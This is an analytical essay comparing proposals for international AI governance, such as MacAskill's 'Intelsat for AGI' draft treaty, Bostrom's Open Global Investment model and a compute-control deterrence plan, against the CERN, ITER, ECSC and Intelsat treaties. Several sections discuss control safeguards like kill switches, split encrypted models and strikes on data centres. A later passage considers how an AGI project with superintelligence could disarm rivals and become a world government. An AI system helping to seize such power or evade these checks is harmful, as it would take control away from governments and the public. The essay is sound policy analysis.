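MIRI's drafts, like most of the plans before them, prohibit some AI development. Governments could instead pool their money for a shared laboratory modelled on CERN without restricting outsiders, so there would be no restrictions to lift later. But not every proposal called a "CERN for AI" works this way. People have also applied the label to MAGIC, which would restrict outsiders.

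### What the older treaties provide

Between them, the AI proposals borrow from three treaties. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) set up a shared laboratory for particle physics. The ITER Agreement (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) covers an experimental fusion reactor that Europe, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in France. The 1951 treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), reproduced by CVCE (1997), put six countries' coal and steel industries under a common High Authority.

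| Treaty | Term | When a member may leave | How the whole arrangement ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN Convention | None | After the convention has been in force for seven years | The members agree to dissolve CERN, or fewer than five remain |
| ITER Agreement | 35 years, plus at most 10 | After ten years, except for the host | The term runs out, or all the parties agree |
| ECSC Treaty | 50 years | No clause in its general provisions | The term ran out in July 2002 |

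CERN's convention does not ban other laboratories, and Article II presupposes that they will exist. CERN must cooperate with laboratories in its member states and, as far as it can, avoid duplicating their work. Only CERN has that duty, so a German university may duplicate CERN's work. CERN must also publish its results or make them generally available, which helps potential competitors.

The convention came into force in September 1954, so members have been able to give notice of withdrawal since 1961. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year following the notice. Members can also leave a single programme, such as one accelerator, once any minimum period for it has passed. Members therefore do not have to fund the laboratory indefinitely, and it has warning before a large contributor leaves.

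ITER has an end date because the machine will wear out and leave radioactive parts behind, not to let competitors in. The last five of its 35 years are for deactivating the machine, after which France takes over the site and a fund for dismantling it. Members may already use fusion technology they developed independently, and they must license what they invent under the agreement to one another, royalty-free, for publicly sponsored fusion research.

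Even so, Article 24 of the ITER agreement handles expiry better than any of the AI plans considered so far. At least eight years before the 35-year agreement expires, ITER's Council must set up a committee to advise on an extension, and the committee has a year to report. The Council must then decide at least six years before expiry. An extension needs unanimity, can't exceed ten years in total, and can't change the nature of ITER's work or the way members share the cost. The members must therefore decide by year 29, and the agreement can't run past year 45 without an amendment.

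A treaty that gave one body an exclusive right to develop AI could copy most of ITER's terms, with an expiry date, a review with a deadline, a limit on renewals and a default outcome if the members disagreed. The unanimity rule would also favour outsiders, because one government could end the exclusive right on schedule by refusing to extend it. Under MIRI's September treaty, by contrast, one government can keep the prohibition on superintelligence in force by objecting to an amendment. Some people would see ITER's unanimity rule as a flaw, since the government that refused might be the one that most wanted to race.

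A member that withdraws from ITER still owes its contribution to the construction cost. If it withdraws while the reactor is operating, it also owes its share of the dismantling cost.

The ECSC's purpose was closer to that of the AI plans, because its founders wanted to control industries that supplied wars. But its High Authority supervised a market and did not make steel. Article 83 left the ownership of mines and steelworks unchanged, and companies continued to compete. The founders had set a fifty-year term for the treaty, which came into force on 23 July 1952 and expired on 23 July 2002, according to CVCE's *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty*.

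The founders of the European Coal and Steel Community regarded their treaty's fifty-year term "almost as an eternity", according to the former European judge Pescatore (2002) in *The ECSC Treaty, origin and model of European unification*. By the time the term ended, a later treaty had merged the Community's institutions with those of the newer European Communities, and coal and steel needed state aid to survive. The two industries were about to come under the common market's ordinary rules. Governments had also prepared for the expiry. CVCE's *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty in 2002* lists a protocol of February 2001 on the financial consequences and a decision of February 2002 on the expiry itself.

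The expiry of the European Coal and Steel Community's treaty is an encouraging precedent for a fixed term, since an important international regime ended without serious harm. It is a much weaker precedent for a long term. The expiry was painless partly because coal and steel mattered less than they had in 1951, and few people expect AI to become less important over time.

### Laboratories that leave their rivals alone

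In a comparison of ways to organise AGI development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that a "CERN for AGI" would not by itself remove competing companies or stop powerful countries from setting up their own projects. A monopoly would require every capable state to sign a separate, binding promise not to set up its own project and to stop its companies from competing, and only that promise would need a clause setting out when it ends.

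Several well-known designs do not promise exclusivity. Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested in 2023 a joint project on AI safety, which would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models. It would be hard to run if nobody else were allowed to build such models. Yoshua Bengio has argued for a network of laboratories under multilateral oversight, partly so that no single one could abuse its lead. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, called its 2024 report *CERN for AI: The EU's Seat at the Table*, which suggests that the EU would be joining others already developing advanced AI.

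The fullest recent version is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo by 29 people, including Bengio. They write for "AI bridge powers", countries with plenty of AI talent, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A bridge power that relies on American or Chinese models can lose access to them or face worse terms, while one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues want these countries to build frontier models together, alongside the American and Chinese firms.

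Limited computing power may make the partnership difficult. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 H100 chips, roughly one fourteenth of the United States' 1,079,000. Five planned European "gigafactories" are each supposed to have more than 100,000 specialised chips by 2027, which would increase capacity considerably, though the United States is building too. The memo also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as people the partnership might attract, but that figure includes anyone who comes from outside the United States and China, even those who have long worked in the United States.

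The partnership would have no natural end. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to nearly $21 billion. A country that paid for one good model and then stopped would soon fall behind again. In this respect the project is more like CERN, which keeps adding programmes, than ITER, which has one machine to build, run and dismantle.

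The Blueprint gives no duration for the partnership or anything else, so its length counts as unstated under the definitions used for the other plans. This doesn't harm outsiders, because the plan includes no exclusive right or compute threshold. However long the partnership lasted, companies in California or Shenzhen would remain free to train new models. So would companies in the member states, since the memo proposes no government restrictions on them and they are expected to build on the shared models.

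The members themselves would want some terms, as CERN's did. Suppose Canada joins, pays for six years and then leaves. CERN's convention divides any surplus among the remaining members when the organisation dissolves, which works for money and equipment. But a trained model is a file, so Canada could leave with a complete copy while the others kept theirs. The partnership would have to decide whether a departing member keeps the model and whether it may pass it on. The Blueprint similarly lets the founders decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for members, release them openly or combine these approaches. Security makes the question harder. Bostrom worries that an international project with staff from around the world would struggle to prevent theft, which hardly matters in fundamental physics but could matter a great deal for AI.

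Abecassis and colleagues argue that the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because the data centres, datasets and trained staff would be useful even if the partnership never reached the frontier. If AI progress stalled, the members could use the infrastructure for national purposes. A member could therefore stop paying and still benefit from its investment, which makes the lack of an end date easier to accept.

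Because the partnership leaves everyone free to develop frontier AI, it does nothing to slow anyone down. MAGIC proposed a monopoly on the grounds that competition made developers careless, and by that reasoning the Blueprint adds another competitor. Abecassis and colleagues hope for the opposite effect, in which a responsible project attracts scarce researchers and its rivals have to behave better to keep theirs. That could happen, but the memo itself uses the language of a race when it tells governments that "a critical window of opportunity is closing".

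Bengio's name is on both the Blueprint and the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The two are compatible because a general prohibition would bind the partnership like any other developer, and it could still build whatever the law allowed. However, the Blueprint sets no capability level at which its members would voluntarily stop. If they wanted such a limit, they would need a second agreement, with its own terms for when it ends.

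### A High Authority for computing power

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 plan, by contrast adds exclusivity. It would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most frontier computing power into one or a few secure sites, starting with existing large data centres. Nobody could do AI research above a compute threshold anywhere else. The organisation would develop safe models, use them mainly to strengthen defences against attacks such as engineered pandemics, and monitor everything the models did outside the sites.

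The threshold would be adjustable, but the plan, like MAGIC's, describes only lowering it as algorithms improve. Even without buying new chips, a university group whose work was legal in the first year might have to move it to a supervised site or stop by the fifth.

Once the situation had stabilised and governments trusted the inspections, states would regain control over a growing share of the computing power used to run models, and the organisation could turn mainly to monitoring. But states would only be running models the organisation had developed, for uses it had approved. The plan doesn't give them back the right to train their own. The shift to monitoring might imply that someone else would eventually develop the models, but the plan doesn't specify who.

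The strategy divides the use of AI into phases but does not say when exclusivity would end. It gives no dates for the phases and does not name who would judge when the situation has become stable. The plan does set fixed terms for the organisation's leaders and describes some of its permitted uses of advanced AI as time-bound, but it sets no such limit on the monopoly itself.

The strategy relies on other checks instead. A large enough minority of member states could impose a pause even if the organisation objected. Remote off switches would let perhaps 30% of the members shut down dangerous computing, though the plan allows for a much higher figure. With 20 members and a 30% rule, any six could turn a site off, so the work would be safe from shutdown only while at least 15 accepted it. As a last resort, a state could attack the sites with missiles, which is why the plan puts them far from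 cities.

These measures protect against a reckless monopoly, but they halt the organisation's work without allowing anyone else to do it. Outsiders remain barred while the sites are shut down, as they would if MAGIC stopped work. If the six objecting states never change their minds, the resulting ban on everyone also lasts indefinitely.

The plan models its fast-moving executive on the ECSC's and cites the Community's quick start as evidence that states can cooperate at speed. France proposed the scheme in May 1950, six governments signed the treaty the following April, and it was in force by July 1952. The plan leaves out the fifty-year term that came with the High Authority. It also gives its own authority considerably more power, since the High Authority never had the sole right to make steel. Fifty years would be far too long for AI, but a ten-year term with reviews like ITER's would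 fit the plan easily and give reluctant governments a date when they could refuse to continue.

Those governments may need one, because the plan expects some of them to join under pressure, and a state that signs because it fears sabotage will look for a way out as soon as the fear passes. Britain, France and other European countries would announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, what AI development might lead them to intervene. They would also prepare to escalate from trade restrictions to sabotage and finally to strikes on data centres. The strategy's author is uncertain whether this approach would do more good than harm.

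If there is no global deal, the strategy suggests that a smaller coalition could start with something like a CERN for AI, open to any country that wants to join, and then draw in the great powers. A government could therefore join a non-exclusive laboratory and, some years later, be helping to enforce a monopoly. CERN's rules offer some protection against this, because every member must accept any amendment to the convention in writing. Members that wanted a monopoly could still sign a separate treaty among themselves.

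### Leaving companies in charge

Under Bostrom's own proposal, the Open Global Investment model of 2025, one or more companies, rather than an international laboratory, would develop AGI. People, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The host government (the United States in his main example) would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. China would then own part of the American project and might feel slightly less need to beat it, though Bostrom doesn't expect shares alone to make rivals give up their own efforts.

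He also has a legal reason for preferring companies to treaties. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue afterwards unless both sides ended it. Congress cut Britain off anyway in 1946, about two years after their second agreement. By contrast, the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue. The atomic example is a problem for every plan that carefully specifies how it will end, because those terms only matter if the strongest member stays until they apply.

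Bostrom intends the model for an intermediate stage between the present and full superintelligence. He thinks governance may need fundamental changes after that stage, and that leaders will then be better placed to design them, perhaps with superintelligent advisers. He does not say when the stage would end or how to recognise that it has ended. He told one reader who objected to the model that he was not offering it to people who want to stop AGI altogether.

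Whether the missing date matters depends on how many companies there are. Bostrom describes one version with several competing firms, which he considers close to the present situation. This version grants no exclusive right, so it can end whenever something better comes along. The other version has a single company, and governments could help keep it the only one. The United States could require a licence for AGI projects, issue only one, and press other countries to ban rivals on their territory. A publicly traded company would then be the exclusive developer. Bostrom doesn't recommend one version over the other.

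He doesn't say when the single licence would stop being exclusive, and some of his safeguards could make the exclusivity harder to end. To reassure foreign investors, the United States would write its promises into laws and treaties, and the company would put some of its data centres abroad. Other countries might even hold cryptographic keys that would let enough of them, acting together, halt the American data centres if the United States broke its promises. The promises cover nationalisation and punitive taxes, and none of them rules out competition. But investors who had paid a monopoly's price for their shares might well treat a second licence as a broken promise, and they could sue and might hold some of the keys. The simplest remedy would be to state the length of the licence in the prospectus before any shares were sold.

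## Intelsat for AGI, an interim monopoly with a review date

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would sell shares in an AI company to people and governments around the world. Governments have already run a strategic technology, satellite communications, in a similar way. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, whose members bought shares in a single global satellite system and voted roughly according to how much they used it. The founding agreement was explicitly temporary and had a target date for its replacement.

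In March 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, proposed Intelsat as a model for developing AGI. In January 2026, MacAskill published a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". It would give one international project exclusivity and require its members to settle on new arrangements by 2045. Neither MAGIC nor GUARD has such a deadline.

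### From 61% of the votes to a cap of 40%

The United States could have built a satellite system alone in the early 1960s. It chose to work with other countries mostly for political reasons, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The Soviet Union led the space race but lagged in communications satellites, so President Kennedy saw a chance of a quick win. Washington also wanted to reach developing countries before they turned communist, and it feared that AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries.

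In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to set up a global satellite system together with other nations. COMSAT would hold the American share of Intelsat and manage its satellites. The US government negotiated only with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. It avoided the United Nations, where it expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. The first governments signed the Intelsat agreement on 20 August 1964.

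The annex in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives COMSAT 61.0% of the votes. Forethought's figure of 60.1% is probably a slip. Later members could take up to 17% of the votes between them, which would reduce each founder's share to 83% of what it had been. That would leave the United States with 50.6% if it started from 61.0%, but only 49.9% if it started from 60.1%, short of the majority that Forethought reports it was guaranteed.

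Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, launches and the type of satellite, needed more than a majority. The winning side had to hold at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member, so COMSAT could never decide them alone, however large its share. After sixty days without agreement, the margin for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. With those three on its side, the United States could wait sixty days and then pass those decisions despite European opposition.

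The Europeans accepted these terms in return for a promise to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans wanted to bargain again later, and the American negotiators tried to delay this for as long as they could. Article IX required Intelsat's governing committee to submit a report by 1 January 1969 that recommended definitive arrangements and considered, among other things, whether to make the interim ones permanent. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the parties were to aim to have a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970. Article IX also required whatever replaced the interim system to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give all parties a chance to contribute to policy.

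The parties missed the target by three years. The committee reported on time, in December 1968, and the first conference opened the following February. The delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, after two more conferences, a preparatory committee, a working group and a compromise from Japan and Australia. The definitive agreement came into force on 12 February 1973. Article XV kept the interim agreement in effect until the definitive one replaced it.

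The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the new terms. No member could cast more than 40% of the board's votes, however heavily it used the satellites. COMSAT kept a management contract for six more years and then lost it. Each state had one vote in the new Assembly of Parties, where matters of substance needed a two-thirds majority (INTELSAT, 2021).

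| Period | American voting share | Rival satellite systems |
|---|---|---|
| Interim agreement, 1964 to 1973 | 61.0% at first, never less than about half | Members treated regional systems as off limits |
| Definitive agreement, 1973 to 2001 | At most 40% on the board | Allowed after consultation |
| Private company, from July 2001 | None as a government; investors received company shares | Competitors like any other |

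The United States could have blocked the change, because the new agreement needed approval from two thirds of the member states, together holding two thirds of the shares, and they could not reach that share without COMSAT. According to Forethought, the United States went along because the early decisions mattered most to it and it had already secured a geostationary system. Satellites in such a system stay above one point on the equator and need only simple, cheap ground stations, so poorer countries could afford to use it.

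### What ended the monopoly

The 1973 definitive agreement weakened Intelsat's exclusivity in law but did not end it in practice. The interim agreement had set out the aim of a single global system in its preamble, but no article forbade rivals. Article XIV of the definitive agreement kept the aim and added a procedure for departing from it. A member that wanted its own international satellites first had to consult the Assembly about radio interference and "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The Assembly had six months to respond and could only make a recommendation.

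Control of rockets probably protected Intelsat more than the treaty did. A 1965 American policy prohibited launching communications satellites from the United States unless they belonged to Intelsat, and Western Europe had no launcher of its own until Ariane in 1979. France and Germany had to use an American rocket to launch Symphonie, their regional satellite, in 1974. Eutelsat, the European regional system, did not begin operating until 1982.

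The United States later changed its policy. Hecker (2005), in *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry*, told Congress that private companies could compete by the 1980s, and that in 1984 President Reagan declared competition with Intelsat to be in the national interest. PanAmSat, the first private company to attempt a global system, began launching satellites in 1988. To protect Intelsat's income, American regulators at first barred such companies from connecting to public telephone networks, then gradually lifted the restrictions.

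Intelsat's main competitor for telephone calls was fibre-optic cable, which avoided the echo and delay of a satellite link. *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, found that these cables served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996. Intelsat still dominated transoceanic television broadcasting in 1996, a market in which it had more satellites and ground stations than anyone else.

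By then its rivals were complaining that it was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax, and some of its members that an intergovernmental body made decisions too slowly. Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would become a private company, and Congress passed a law in 2000 to ensure that it did. On 18 July 2001 it transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda. A small intergovernmental organisation remained to monitor its public service obligations.

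Renegotiation cut the American share of the votes on roughly the schedule the founders had planned, but Intelsat's dominance lasted until others had rockets, cables and American permission to compete. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects a review to end an AI monopoly. Europe was free to develop a launcher while Intelsat dominated the market, and the treaty did not restrict cables, but under a compute threshold, outsiders could not lawfully build the large models they would need to catch up.

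### What the draft treaty reserves for the project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out MacAskill's proposal and includes a plain-English treaty in an appendix. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential to that supply, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and would eventually build superintelligence.

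Member countries would need the project's approval to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, and would accept oversight to check that the model was not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". The project's exclusivity therefore covers systems that might lead to AGI, while large models for other purposes can be trained elsewhere with approval. A pharmaceutical company in Germany could ask to train a very large model of human biology, for example, but a laboratory there could not train an automated AI researcher of the same size. In the proposal's stricter summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improve, and would have to do so to keep covering frontier models.

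The treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, so MacAskill proposes incentives for them to comply. A non-member that respected the threshold and committed no cyberattacks on members would be "in good standing" and would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would exclude all other non-members from AI-related trade.

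### The case for a short monopoly

MacAskill wants the project to have "at least a short-term monopoly", mainly because it would buy time. He takes seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and make progress far faster than people could. A developer with no rival could pause partway through to check whether its systems are safe, which is hard to do with a rival close behind. MacAskill thinks that pausing for even a few months now and then might be very valuable. A monopoly would also make it easier to protect a model from theft, to develop helpful uses of AI before dangerous ones, and to forbid some uses altogether.

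To widen the lead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill acknowledges that this would bring AGI sooner, but would "gladly" accept that in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. MIRI's researchers would presumably think this a terrible trade, because they doubt that the first AI researchers would solve alignment in time.

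Most of this argument applies only for a limited time. If the intelligence explosion happens and everyone survives it, the months of breathing space will have served their purpose, and if progress turns out to be gradual, there was less need for them. The argument therefore supports a temporary monopoly better than the reasoning behind GUARD does, since that reasoning rests partly on a permanent danger of misuse. The risk of theft is an exception, because a stolen superintelligence would be as dangerous in year ten as in year one.

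The intended partners also have reasons to sign early. The United States would share costs, recruit foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies would get a say in a technology that might otherwise leave them powerless. If the United States preferred to go alone, the Dutch could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and others could close their markets or start a rival project, as Europe did with Airbus. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today but expects them to become more credible if governments come to believe AGI is near.

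MacAskill describes the proposal as work in progress on a line of research he doesn't plan to continue, and is almost certain that its specifics are wrong. He points out that nobody has governed anything this way before. He also worries that a committee of governments might be slow or make worse decisions than well-regulated companies, and that so much power in one organisation invites abuse. He has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal. He now gives more weight to the possibility of a milder intelligence explosion and to the chance that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, either of which would reduce the need for the monopoly.

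### When the interim period ends

The draft treaty would set up an interim arrangement. Definitive arrangements must follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The interim period would therefore be much shorter if AGI were developed soon than if the arrangement ran until 2045.

| AGI arrives | Five years later | Deadline that applies | Time between AGI and the deadline |
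|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2035 | 2035 | Five years |
| 2043 | 2048 | 2045 | About two years |
| Never | No such date | 2045 | None |

In the first case, the project would have had AGI for up to five years before the members had to replace the interim terms. MacAskill has this case in mind when he argues for waiting, because people would by then know much more about AGI and could use it to help design its government.

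If AGI came in 2043, the members would have only about two years, and less if it came later. The Intelsat parties took four years to negotiate and ratify terms for a technology they understood fairly well, so a government that expected AGI in the 2040s would be wise to start talks before it arrived.

In the third case, nobody has built AGI by 2045, and other developers have needed permission for large training runs for nearly two decades to protect the world from it. The 2045 limit ends the interim term, which would never expire if it ran only from the arrival of AGI. But the members would then have to write permanent rules for AGI without having seen one, which the interim period was meant to avoid, so they might reasonably sign another interim agreement instead.

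None of these dates requires exclusivity to end. The definitive arrangements could open AGI development to everyone or keep the monopoly permanently with different voting shares. Unlike the 1964 agreement, MacAskill's draft doesn't list principles that its successor must respect. It also has no equivalent of the report and conference that started the Intelsat talks a year before the target date.

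### Who declares that AGI exists

The five-year period can't start until somebody decides that AGI has arrived. The draft leaves this to an expert committee "if necessary", without specifying who appoints its members, what evidence they may demand or how they vote.

The committee's task would be hard even if everyone were honest. MacAskill defines AGI as a system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful tasks people can do, and do them more cheaply than the relevant people at any level of expertise. The definition in his earlier report with Hadshar covers only cognitive tasks. Read literally, the treaty's definition also covers physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, which would require capable and affordable robots. The committee could therefore correctly find that AGI did not yet exist, even if a project's software outperformed every living scientist,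 because human plumbers still cost less than robots.

Cost could also delay the deadline. Suppose that in 2030 the project has a system that can do every job but uses so much computing power that it costs twice as much as a human worker. Better chips solve this problem by 2033, and the committee takes another year to confirm this. The deadline then moves from 2035 to 2039. Members who liked the interim terms would have a motive to argue for each of those delays, and the project itself would hold most of the evidence. The deadline could not move past 2045, however.

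Appointing the committee isn't on the treaty's list of major decisions. If it counts as an ordinary decision, it needs only a simple majority of votes, which the United States holds by itself.

### If the deadline passes

The draft has no rule for what happens if the members reach the deadline without an agreement. One reading is that the interim arrangement continues until they have one. Intelsat, on which MacAskill draws heavily, worked this way. General treaty law also supports this reading, because a duty to negotiate a replacement doesn't by itself end the treaty.

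The alternative reading is that the interim arrangement lapses, because a treaty that was only the basis for something temporary has no authority after its term ends. Members would then be free to train whatever they liked. This reading is harder to defend, because drafters who intend a treaty to expire normally say so in the text.

Whether the old terms continue or lapse determines who gains from a deadlock. If they continue, the United States, which holds 52% of the votes and likes the terms best, can negotiate slowly and reject every offer without losing anything. If they lapse, the other members gain strong leverage, but anyone could use it, including a government that wanted to end the monopoly so that it could race. Once AGI exists, an accidental return to open competition might be the worst outcome.

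A treaty could avoid both problems by making a deadlock disadvantage mainly the largest member. For instance, if the members had no agreement by the deadline, the treaty could keep the ban on outside training but limit each country to 40% of the votes, the cap that the United States accepted in 1971. Every member would still have something to negotiate about, and the safety rules would stay in place during the negotiations.

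The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause either. Members of Intelsat could leave on three months' notice under both agreements, so an unhappy government always had some way to put pressure on the others. A member of Intelsat for AGI that was tired of waiting for the review would instead have to rely on general treaty law, which usually allows withdrawal only if every member consents.

### Counting the votes

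Voting shares match equity shares. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would share 10%, and later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. These appear to include changing the compute threshold and approving outside training runs, which affect how long exclusivity lasts and how much it covers, because neither is on the list of major decisions. The United States could therefore approve a large training run by an American company and refuse one by a Japanese company.

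Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include what constraints to put on the AGI's values and whether to deploy models, release their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or amend the treaty. A successor treaty would almost certainly count as an amendment, so the other members, who together have 48% of the votes, could not adopt one without the United States.

The American veto isn't surprising, since the United States could have stopped Intelsat's definitive agreement too. But that agreement, adopted in 1971, gave the other members a way around an American veto. An amendment could take effect if two thirds of the states with two thirds of the shares ratified it, or if 85% of the states did so "regardless of the amount of investment shares" they held. Among nine founders, 85% means eight, so a similar clause would let the others adopt a successor over American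 objections. It would also make the United States much less likely to sign.

The United States needs another 14.7 points to pass a major decision. The other eight founders have 15, so all nine together would have 67%, barely enough. If the eight split their 15 points equally, losing any one of them would lower the total to 65.1%. But no small founder would have a veto, because the United States could pass the decision with every other founder opposed. It could get the missing votes from the countries in good standing and a few later buyers, or from the later buyers alone.

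MacAskill's summary has a rule against this, under which major decisions must also have the support of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. His draft treaty text omits the rule. The omission is probably an oversight, since he wrote both for the same note, but the two versions distribute power very differently.

Company shareholders could further strengthen the American position. Companies may buy equity but get no vote, and the draft doesn't specify what happens to the votes their shares would have carried. If companies bought the whole 23% and the vote count excluded those shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. That is just over two thirds, so it could amend the treaty alone, including to move the 2045 deadline.

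This result depends on companies buying nearly all of the 23 points. The United States reaches exactly two thirds when 22 points drop out of the count, because 52 is two thirds of 78. Other countries could keep it below two thirds by buying slightly more than one of the 23 points. Canada or the European Union could presumably afford that, if the project reserved some shares for governments.

A more awkward version of the problem could arise on the first day. The project would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. Unsold shares have no owner to vote them, so before the first sale the United States would again have 52 out of 77 votes. It could make every major decision alone at first, but would lose that power as the project sold shares to other countries. Its simple majority would also let it decide questions such as when to hold the next sale, unless the members treated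 that as a change to the treaty.

The drafters of 1964 avoided this by requiring a fixed number of votes beyond those of the largest member, so that member could not decide alone, even if the total number of votes changed. MacAskill could copy this formula without reducing the American share.

His summary also includes physical safeguards. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of an encrypted model, which nobody could run unless two thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards would restore much of the founders' veto, since a majority vote alone wouldn't be enough to decrypt the model. But the draft treaty includes neither, and MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse the kill switches.

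### A world government before the review

The most serious objection to the five-year review is that it may come too late to matter. MacAskill and Hadshar make most of this argument themselves in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), where they consider how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it.

Somebody would have to decide what values and instructions the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control something far more capable than anyone else had. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army of machines, disarm its rivals without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence. The project could still hand power back by releasing its models or giving them to other governments,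 but nobody could force it to.

MacAskill and Hadshar don't predict this outcome, since progress might hit bottlenecks or competitors might soon catch up. The danger depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and whether the project can manage without outside suppliers. They think a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government could take it over first. An international project has no government above it, and if it includes the countries that make the chips, fewer outsiders could stop it.

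The Intelsat for AGI proposal would put an AGI project in the hands of several democracies under an explicitly interim arrangement. Its rationale is that designing a good world government is extremely hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. The founders should therefore leave the matter open for now and bind themselves to renegotiate after a set number of years, as Intelsat's founders did.

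A faster intelligence explosion would strengthen the case for a review over a permanent constitution written in advance, but it would also leave anyone less able to act against a project that ignored its review deadline. MacAskill's note mentions an economy that doubles every year as a possibility that political leaders might come to take seriously. If that growth began when AGI arrived, the economy would be 32 times larger by the time the review was due five years later, and the members would be renegotiating with whoever had controlled that growth.

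Intelsat's history offers little reassurance, because the allies' bargaining power grew over time. Europe could wait in 1964 because everyone expected the American advantage to fade. Forethought concedes that if American dominance in AI grows over time, the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control. It also points out that American dependence on foreign chip suppliers could end once the country owns enough chips to develop AGI. The allies would then have less bargaining power at the review than when they signed. The 2025 report's questions for future work include whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments after one of them had gained a decisive advantage.

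Having several governments in charge is supposed to reduce the risk of autocracy. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If one leader can do it alone, the risk is 20%. If four have to conspire, it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

The result depends on how many leaders it takes. Under the draft treaty, ordinary decisions take only one. For major decisions, the United States and a single large buyer might be enough, which gives 0.2², or 4%. The founders' rule in MacAskill's summary would require six, which gives about 0.006%. The 20% behind these figures is invented, so they are only illustrative, but they show how much the missing sentence in the treaty could matter.

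The model also assumes that leaders go bad independently of one another. A reader of the note doubted this, because voters in different democracies increasingly share political divisions, and a movement that won power in one might win in several. The reader wanted global governance that could survive many failures at once, especially those with a common cause. Another reader objected that democracies have proved themselves only where elected leaders could not seize so much power so quickly, and preferred to train AI across many small computers with many owners.

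An earlier review would help with the bargaining problem. A treaty could require members to meet before the project deployed a system able to automate AI research, while the chip suppliers still had something to withhold. Members would know less about AGI then than five years after it arrived, so they would probably still need the later review.

Another possible answer builds on MacAskill's draft, which makes the constraints on the AGI's values a major decision and suggests that they prevent the AGI from being loyal to any one country or person. The members could add a constraint that the AGI refuse to help anyone keep the interim terms in place after they expire. This would need a two-thirds vote, which the United States could block, and alignment methods good enough for the other members to trust that the AGI would refuse.

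## AI 2040 and how long limits can hold

MacAskill's interim terms could run until 2045, so his plan depends on governments keeping to them for nearly two decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, doubts that a deal to restrain AI would last much longer than that, and thinks people should make good use of the time it gives them. *AI 2040*, the plan the team published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

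Kokotajlo and his five co-authors recommend this course but don't predict it. They put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%, according to the summary of the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### A shared ceiling for many developers

Under the deal, the two governments would control the supply of new AI chips, track down nearly all the old ones, and have companies move them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. New training runs would pause, then resume under what Kokotajlo and his colleagues call total research transparency, where companies publish how they train their frontier models. This would let foreign regulators object to dangerous methods and competitors copy good ones.

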